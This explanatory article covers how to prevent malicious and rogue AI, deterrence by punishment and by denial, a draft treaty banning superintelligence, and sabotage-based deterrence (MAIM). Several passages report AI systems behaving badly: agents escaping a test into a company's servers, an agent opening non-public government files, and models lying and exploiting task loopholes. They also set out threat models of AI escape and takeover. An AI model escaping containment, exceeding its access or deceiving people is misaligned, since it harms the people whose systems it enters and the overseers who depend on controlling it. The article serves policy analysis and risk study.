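# Preventing malicious AI systems and the risks of conflict between AI systems

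## What is to be prevented, and who could be hurt

People use AI systems to break into computers, steal and deceive, and some researchers fear that people will one day use them to kill on a large scale. AI systems also do harm that nobody asked for. Work on preventing both kinds of harm draws on computer security, nuclear deterrence theory and AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under control. A smaller body of work covers what would happen to everyone else if AI systems fought each other.

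Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI system to attack a bank. The system finds a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run, and starts using it to break in. The bank's own AI system, which monitors the network, detects the intrusion and traces it to the flaw. Within hours, the software's supplier sends every customer an emergency fix. A hospital at the other end of the country keeps its patient records on the same software. The fix is incompatible with something on the hospital's older machines, so the records go offline and the nurses have to start writing on paper.

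The gang's system is a malicious AI, one that people have built, altered or directed to cause serious harm. The bank's is a defensive AI, which people use to prevent, detect, contain or repair harm from other AI systems or their users. The hospital is a bystander, an organisation harmed by a conflict it is not part of. Harm to bystanders is called spillover, whether accidental or planned.

Most parts of this fictional scene have already happened separately. In November 2026 the security research group Calif published a critical flaw in Java, which Calif says 90% of the 500 largest American companies use. Otto (2026) reported in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that one researcher with an AI coding tool found the flaw in about an hour, using under $200 of computing. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix the same day, and nobody had reported an attack by then. Some hospital record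 systems also use Java, so American hospital staff searched their networks and medical devices for the flaw. According to UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability*, the American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospitals' work.

Cyberattacks and technical faults can both take hospital systems offline. A 2021 attack on Ireland's health service led to many thousands of cancelled appointments and put some hospitals back on paper records, according to The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen in Ireland?* (2026). University Hospitals, an American group, disconnected its systems from the internet after noticing unusual activity on its servers, and had to reschedule appointments and elective procedures, according to News 5 Cleveland's *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted*.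 The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) describes a November 2026 fault at Microsoft, with no attacker involved, that left hundreds of British hospitals and surgeries unable to confirm appointments or open patient information.

Defensive AI may also cause outages indirectly. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes part of that month's trouble at American banks to a quick run of security patches for flaws that AI had found. This is a think tank's opinion, and JPMorgan Chase itself reported only a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Still, a hurried patch is an ordinary way for systems to fail, so anyone who wants to protect the hospital has to guard against that as well as break-ins.

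### Models, weights and chips

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. Its behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Its weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned, and anyone who has a copy of them and the computers to run them can use the model. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights. For the most capable models, it takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A government can count chips because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and power, but it can't easily call back weights, which are a file. Much of the argument over prevention depends on this difference.

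An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, for instance on the web, with little or no human oversight. This definition roughly follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Early work on deliberate harm

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system could become dangerous into eight categories, according to whether the danger arises before or after deployment and whether it comes from someone's intent, someone's mistake, the environment, or the system's changes to itself. He concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can also build in all the other faults in the taxonomy.

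A year later, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked how someone might make such a system. They followed the custom in computer security of publishing attacks so that others can fix the holes, but withheld design details that would help a wrongdoer. Most of what they published is about who might make such a system and under what conditions. They listed eleven kinds of possible maker, including militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and even AI safety researchers who want to protect their funding. They thought any of these makers would be helped by secret, proprietary code and by the lack of an expert board to review AI research. But they also noted that open code lets less skilled people turn a safe system into a harmful one, and admitted that they did not know how to prevent this. Yampolskiy presented the paper to general readers in *These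 researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, where he repeated his claim about the hardest case.

The claim seems weaker than it sounds. If a malicious designer can include every accidental fault, then the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accident. It doesn't follow that deliberate systems will be common, or that a defender has fewer ways to stop them. Someone building one deliberately needs chips and accomplices and may fear prison, and each of these gives the authorities a way to intervene that they wouldn't have with a pure accident. The grid has held up better than the argument. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

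In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), a group of 26 that included Yampolskiy, considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to lower the cost of attacks, and so to increase both the number of people who could attack and the number of targets worth attacking. AI would also make defence cheaper. They analysed whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the long run, but left the question open.

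Brundage and colleagues said defence would probably win where the fix is visible, needs little coordination, and suits the incentives of whoever has to apply it. Governments and major corporations, which have the most to lose, could get protection early. Small firms, poorer states, individuals and organisations that are slow to change their technology would depend on someone else building protection into the products they buy, or selling it cheaply. A hospital with old machines seems to belong to this second group. Brundage and colleagues also warned that without a serious effort, attackers would be difficult to identify and punish, and that the result could be a constant level of low- to medium-scale attacks.

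They deliberately left out conflict that spirals out of control through ever-faster autonomous weapons, though they thought this threat was real and urgent. Yampolskiy had written only one sentence about wars between AI systems, saying that they might be extremely dangerous to humanity. So the early literature has plenty about attackers, a fair amount about defenders, and very little about people caught between them.

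### Two kinds of deterrence

If attackers are difficult to trace and punish, much of what people normally mean by deterrence may not work. Center on Law and Security (2015) defines deterrence as influencing an adversary's costs and benefits to keep him from doing something you don't want him to do. Atlantic Council (2021) distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, a distinction that the Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces to 1960.

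Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the actor suffer for the act. A speed camera deters speeding only if it records the car, the number plate can be traced to the owner, and the driver believes that the fine will come. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of securing a car against thieves. Denial does not require identifying the actor, since a lock works whoever the thief is.

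The standard formula, as in the encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory*, covers both. A threat deters when

*chance of punishment × cost of punishment > chance of success × benefit of success*

Punishment affects the left side, and denial mostly affects the right. The left side is easier to weaken than it looks, because the chance of punishment is the product of the chances that the three conditions hold: somebody sees the act, identifies its author, and then carries out the threat.

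In an invented example, a car is worth $10,000 to a thief who has a 60% chance of success, so the theft is worth $6,000 to him on average. He would pay $40,000 to stay out of prison. The police notice 90% of thefts, identify the thief in 20% of those, and get a conviction in 80% of the cases where they identify him. His chance of prison is therefore 14.4%, which gives an expected cost of $5,760. This is less than $6,000, so he steals the car. If the police identify twice as many thieves, the expected cost doubles and he is deterred. A better lock that cuts his chance of success to 20% also deters him, even without better police work, because the theft is then worth only $2,000.

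With AI systems, the first two conditions are often the weak ones. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. OpenAI noticed in August and wrote to a public mailbox on 10 September, and the news took five more days to reach the government's cyber department, according to The Irish Times. In this case, the responsible company came forward by itself. Lawyers advising companies on such incidents now say that AI makes attribution harder, as in The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026).

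Denial has a drawback too, because it may divert attackers to easier targets. Swan notes that a thief who meets a well-secured car is likely to look for an easier one. If the big banks harden their systems and the hospitals do not, some of the attackers may target the hospitals instead.

### Three sources of danger

Surveys of AI risk usually treat human misuse and loss of control separately, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does under separate headings. For prevention, it helps to add a third risk, which is that a state's powerful AI can frighten rivals even if nobody misuses it or loses control of it. These risks need different remedies because preventing each one means influencing different people.

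With a malicious AI, those people are its makers and users. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about criminals using ARTEX, an open-source tool that connects existing AI models to hacking programs. Its developer wrote it for security testing. The operator names a target and the software works out how to get in. Enikos' *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account that draws on The Washington Post, describes two of the FBI's examples. In one, hackers took personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they broke into a cloud backup provider and tried to use its connections to customers to enter more than 2,250 separate Microsoft 365 environments. Those customers were exposed only because they used that provider. The developer took the tool down in October, after reports of criminal use, but by then others knew that the method worked.

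Gangs of this kind want money and the freedom to spend it, so the threat of punishment can deter them, at least where the police can reach them. It has little effect on a doomsday cult, or on someone who wants to die and kill others too (both are on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list). Terrorism researchers faced the same problem earlier, and NSI (2024) surveys how they extended deterrence theory to address it, for instance with "triadic" deterrence, which threatens a state that shelters the group. Denial applies to all of these people, because even a fanatic can't carry out an attack without the means.

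A state that builds a powerful AI has far more to lose than a gang, including territory, an economy and officials who want to stay in office. States are therefore the classic targets of deterrence, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed arrangement in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, depends on their having so much to lose. A government is harder to deter if it expects its AI to make it invulnerable. In terms of the formula, it sees an enormous benefit on the right, and on the left a punishment that no one will be able to carry out once it has won. A government that expects to lose everything if a rival gets there first may be just as hard to deter. States also disagree about which systems are malicious, since a state can regard its AI as national defence while a rival regards the same AI as malicious. Yampolskiy thought that telling a malevolent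 AI from a merely better weapon would become an important problem in its own right.

A rogue AI acts outside the control of any person or organisation, whatever its makers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. TechRadar's opinion piece on the incident is titled *When the attacker has no human left to catch*. The title describes the difficulty with rogue AI but overstates it for this incident, because there was a company to hold responsible. Liability or the loss of a licence can deter developers from carelessness, provided they face that threat before an AI escapes.

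After an AI system escapes, it is much less clear whom a threat would be aimed at. It might be aimed at the system itself, if the system has something like an interest in continuing to run. But Yampolskiy pointed out that somebody could blackmail an AI that has a drive for self-preservation into doing harm, so it would be odd to build in that drive for the sake of deterrence. That leaves denial, which for an escaped system means closing the security holes it could use and cutting off the computers it runs on. The three sources can also overlap, since thieves can steal a state's weights and a gang can lose control of its own agent.

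There are five competing views on how to respond to these dangers. The first is to ban the most dangerous systems by international agreement, and the second is for states to deter each other from building them. The third is to keep chips, weights and know-how away from malicious actors, and the fourth is to use defensive AI to beat the attackers. The fifth is that conflict between AI systems is itself a main danger, even when one side is defending. Proponents disagree about whether outsiders could detect a forbidden project in time, whether attack or defence has the advantage, whether anyone could stop a system that has already spread, and how to judge the harm to bystanders and what evidence to use.

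## Banning dangerous AI by international agreement

People who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, worry less about who builds it than about whether anyone could control it. If nobody can, a careful company that builds it is about as dangerous as a criminal gang that does, because both end up with a rogue AI. People in countries with no AI industry would be in as much danger as anyone else, and stopping only malicious developers wouldn't protect them.

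Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, turned this argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think control is not yet possible because of how developers make AI. Training sets billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read from them why a system made a choice or how it will act in a new situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks even though their developers try to prevent it. People can correct such a system while it is weaker than they are, but they may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

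The argument for a ban doesn't depend on catastrophe being certain. Scher and colleagues ask what governments should do about a 10% chance of human extinction, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents evidently gave a lower chance, so experts disagree about whether the risk is that high.

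However, the argument holds only if everyone stops. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Every developer can therefore say that the race would continue without them, and Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part.

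A ban would also keep superintelligence away from criminals and governments that would misuse it, so someone who doubts the extinction argument could still support a ban. It would do much less about today's malicious AI, because the gangs that use ARTEX run it on existing models, which the draft would still let people use.

### What the draft would ban

In Article I the parties promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system for that, so under the draft governments would presume that any unauthorised project over the limits was an attempt at superintelligence, whatever its owner said it was for.

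Scher and colleagues propose limiting computation. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance approval and monitoring |
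| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. One inspector from the United States and one from China, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The run could use only methods from an approved list. Officials could grant exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, even for runs above the ban threshold.

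By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. The draft can't undo that, so it limits how much anyone may improve those models (last row of the table).

To see how the limits work, take an invented company that owns 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and wants to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the draft's assumptions about speed, each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the company's chips together do 2 × 10¹⁸. The run would need

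*3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁸ = 1.5 million seconds*

which is a little over 17 days. It would pass the monitored threshold within an hour and a half and the ban on the sixth day. The company would have to declare the size of the run before starting, and the answer would be no.

The company might try to train the model secretly. To prevent this, Article V requires governments to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs and use them remotely. With 16 chips, the company would reach the threshold for monitoring in about a week, but it would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban and about six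 to finish its model. It could try to link many small clusters, though the draft also forbids this. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The section on detection discusses whether inspectors could find enough of them.

### Why the ban extends to research

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding better methods, which have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. The ban applies at a hundred times the computation at which monitoring begins, a gap that this rate of progress would close in a little over four years. Someone with 16 chips could then take a week, without telling anybody, to train a system as capable as one that requires a banned run today. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind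 current language models, matched about two years of ordinary progress.

Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored sites. Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from teaching or publishing on prohibited topics, as well as from running experiments. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

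One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. It is still unsettled whether the US Constitution permits this.

The restriction on research looks like the weakest part of the draft. Unlike a chip, a better training method may be only a few lines of mathematics, and the person who finds it may have been working on something legal. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That might work while the field is still small. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but say they can't find a way to avoid it.

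All these numbers are also becoming outdated, since the authors based them on the methods of mid-2025 and call them guesses. At the usual rate of progress, a training run at the legal limit can match one that used three times as much computation a year earlier. Once existing systems can do a good deal of AI research themselves, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

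### Who would run it, and what happens to outsiders

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, starting with the United States and China, which could admit others later. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect sites, maintain the list of approved methods and propose changes to the limits. Its Director-General could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council agreed to it. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

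Parties to the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that stay outside it, though those states could still rent monitored chips remotely. A state would therefore have to join to own AI chips without other states treating this as a threat. If a party cheated, or an outsider started building superintelligence, the other parties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project directly, including through sabotage, which the next section covers.

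The comparison with nuclear weapons is not very comforting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same. The world has lived with these four exceptions, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it could not live with even one exception to a ban on it.

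### Objections

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that, on the present course, the United States and China will not reach an AI treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty has no chance because two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. The brothers also say that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. They expect a deal only after an AI disaster kills many people, and they expect Trump and Xi to make it directly.

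American presidents can make some agreements without the Senate, so the difficulty with ratification may not prevent a ban. But a later president can easily abandon such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They accept that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. Waiting for a disaster would be politically easier, but it would mean stopping after somebody has trained the dangerous system, which they think is too late.

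Even setting the Senate aside, the timing is bad for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, adds that cheating would be hard to spot because AI has so many ordinary uses, and that states are reluctant to limit something whose military value they can't yet estimate.

In October 2026, the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University warned in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the language of "arms control" could be used to write existing American advantages into international rules. He said that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technologies. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. They argue that the United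 States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and use that threat to get a deal that slows both countries.

Threats like this may backfire. The Fudan director predicted that China would respond to restrictions by becoming more self-reliant, and that Washington would then see this as a new threat and add more restrictions. A threat is more useful in bargaining if the other side believes a deal will end it, and current American policy gives China little reason to believe that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States must stay ahead, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

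Some Americans have the opposite fear. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the US government to talk but sign nothing, arguing that limits on American firms would let other countries catch up. Under the draft, the same ceiling would apply to everyone, so the United States would give up its technological lead over time, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. But American companies could keep running their existing models, while a Chinese company couldn't legally train an equivalent if it hadn't already. A negotiator might reduce this American advantage by restricting the strongest existing models or sharing access to them, but either would make the deal harder to win support for in Washington.

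A halt would also deprive everyone of whatever better AI would have brought, possibly including medicines, for decades. Frudd reported that after the November summit Trump said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Scher and colleagues argue that people would keep current AI and that narrow uses could go on improving. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would have reason to accept almost any economic loss to remove it, but someone who puts it at one in ten thousand and expects AI to cure major diseases may decide that a halt is not worthwhile. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. Much of this disagreement is therefore about the probability of extinction and the length of the halt, and better safety research could narrow it.

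The last objection is that a government could use the ban's enforcement powers against its critics. Enforcers would see companies' code and data, keep track of researchers, and possibly be able to switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards.

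The comparison works only if superintelligence is both near and controllable by the few people who own it. Shared control is a better safeguard against one great power than against two acting together, since smaller states would have no vote on the Council at the start. Shared control could also paralyse the agreement. The Council must agree by consensus to any challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspect site at another party's request. China or the United States could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each would remain free to spy on the other, and the draft relies heavily on this spying.

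### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but the measures under discussion fall far short of a ban. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the draft's sense.

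Neither the dialogue nor the channel restrains development or includes verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They are modeled on the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and later used during two wars in the Middle East. Countries can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

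An incident channel between governments could still help bystanders, though it wouldn't stop a company from building an AI agent that escapes. If an agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the American government.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says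 the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under the two countries' human control but no specific limits on military systems.

Nobody has explained what would count as a major operation, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. The understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. If both armies followed it, it might make an accidental war less likely. But it concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could follow it fully while training the most powerful systems they can.

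After the summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety, Frudd reported. But he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. That position is hard to reconcile with an international body that could refuse training runs in American data centres. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits than he does. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but this has not become law.

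China and the United States set the November round of their AI dialogue for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Three days before the planned meeting, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A binding rule on that would be the first result of these talks to constrain developers. However, it would still let them train whatever they liked, and a model can escape or be stolen before release.

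## Deterring states with the threat of sabotage

Under the draft treaty, governments would try diplomacy and sanctions before they sabotaged a forbidden project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put sabotage first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that great powers would keep to a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check on the other. But a state doesn't need a treaty to spy on a rival's data centres or attack them. They expect states to do this to any rival that seems about to pull far ahead in AI, and the threat of sabotage to make everyone hold back, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

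In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney points out that MAIM is both a forecast and a proposal. Someone can believe that states will sabotage each other's AI and still think sabotage is a bad way to keep the peace.

### Why a rival would interfere

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans lose control of it, the rogue AI endangers China as much as anyone. If they keep control, they can use it to design new weapons faster than China can respond to them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that locate hidden nuclear submarines and missile defences that can stop a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken China's nuclear deterrent. So China has a reason to interfere whether it expects the Americans to keep control or lose it.

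China could try to catch up instead of sabotaging US projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could get a decisive lead, since their AI abilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and colleagues think a lead of months could become too large to close once AI systems do AI research with no humans involved, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

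They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This precedent shows that a great power will consider a preventive attack, but may tolerate a frightening rival rather than start a war.

### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options as an escalation ladder. The state first spies on its rival to learn what it is building. It can then turn to covert sabotage, some of which the victim might mistake for ordinary faults, and after that to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The next step is physical strikes on the same targets, though Hendrycks and colleagues think states probably wouldn't need them. The last is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

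They believe a government couldn't protect its project well enough to ignore the threat of sabotage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Insiders and hackers would still be a danger after it opened.

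Several measures are meant to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would keep chips away from extremists and reckless regimes, whom threats may not deter.

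Building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, would also help bystanders, as would transparency about what the data centres do. Rivals have no reason to attack a data centre if inspectors, or perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site complies, can show that it just runs everyday services. Transparency would matter more than distance to the hospital in the opening example, which could lose its records in an attack on a data centre a thousand miles away.

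Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want better AI to accept inspections eventually, because inspections would lower the risk of sabotage.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how reliable the sabotage has to be. A state gains *V* if its project finishes, and pays *K* to try. Its rivals detect the project with probability *d* and, if they detect it, stop it with probability *s*. On average the state gains

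*V × (1 − d × s) − K*

and it holds back if this is negative, which happens when

*d × s > 1 − K/V*

If a state values success at 100 and gives up 20 by trying, its rivals need more than an 80% chance of stopping the project to deter it. A 90% chance of detecting the project and an 80% chance of stopping it once detected give a 72% chance overall, which is too low. Raising those chances to 95% and 90% gives 85.5%, which is enough.

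| Case | Chance that rivals stop the project | Chance they need | Average gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 100, cost 20 | 72% | 80% | +8 |
| Same, with better spying and sabotage | 85.5% | 80% | −5.5 |
| Same, but the prize is worth 1,000 | 85.5% | 98% | +125 |
| Prize 100, but only 5 of the cost is still to pay | 85.5% | 95% | +9.5 |

The third row is a problem for MAIM because its proponents say that superintelligence could bring permanent dominance over all rivals. The more a government believes this, the closer to perfect the sabotage has to be to deter it. A serious chance of losing control of superintelligence would make it less attractive, but only to a government that believes the danger is real. The last row matters because AI companies are already building the data centres for commercial reasons. Once the companies have paid for them, a state gives up little by continuing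 to pursue superintelligence.

The model leaves out repeated attempts and retaliation. If enough chips survive for the state in the second row to try again at half the cost, being able to retry twice turns its average loss of 5.5 into a gain of about 1.6. A saboteur that fears a military response may also decide not to act. If rivals could stop 90% of the projects they detect but would try only 70% of the time, the chance of stopping a project falls from 85.5% to about 60%.

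The model also assigns holding back a value of zero, but a frightened government would rate it lower. If it expects a rival to win the race once it stops, and rates that outcome at −30, it will carry on and accept an average loss of 5.5. So MAIM has to restrain both sides at once, and each side has to believe that the other is restrained.

### Unclear red lines

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. These require, among other things, that nobody can do what is forbidden without crossing a red line, and that the other side can see when the line is crossed. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

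Abecassis thinks this is far too late, since the next step may be superintelligence. A country can also approach the line so gradually that no single step justifies an attack. AI systems already help with AI research, and each new model will probably help a little more. Even developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and a foreign government would find it harder still. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same problem, which the later section on detection covers.

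Abecassis also argues that the reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. But a threat to punish a state for crossing a line has little force if nobody can tell without inspections whether the state has crossed it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, because under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. If all other communication fails, a state can use its first acts of sabotage to signal that a rival has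 gone too far.

The power grid is not a very good comparison because no country gets closer to blacking out the United States through ordinary business, whereas an AI company gets closer to automated research every time it improves its programming tools. Delaney offers a closer comparison with the Russian aircraft that test NATO's airspace. Nobody has defined exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nobody would shoot. This suggests that a vague threat can restrain a rival, although it has not stopped the flights.

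Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities are easier to see, but stopping a rival there means preventing advanced AI altogether, so the result would look a lot like the draft treaty's ban, enforced by sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines once inspections exist.

### The risk of war

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the best-known critiques of MAIM. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat isn't believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Each would study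 the other with near-paranoid intensity and might easily misread what it saw, which they said could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States with poor information and much to fear might attack early anyway, and agreed escalation ladders and inspections would give them other options first. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say this describes the bid for total dominance better than the attempt to stop it.

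Both sides of this dispute depend on what governments would do if nobody proposed MAIM to them. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that neither Washington nor Beijing now expects a sudden defeat. If he is right, a declared policy of sabotage would create a danger that doesn't exist yet. He concedes that perceptions could change. If both governments came to fear a sudden defeat, they would be better off having already discussed escalation ladders.

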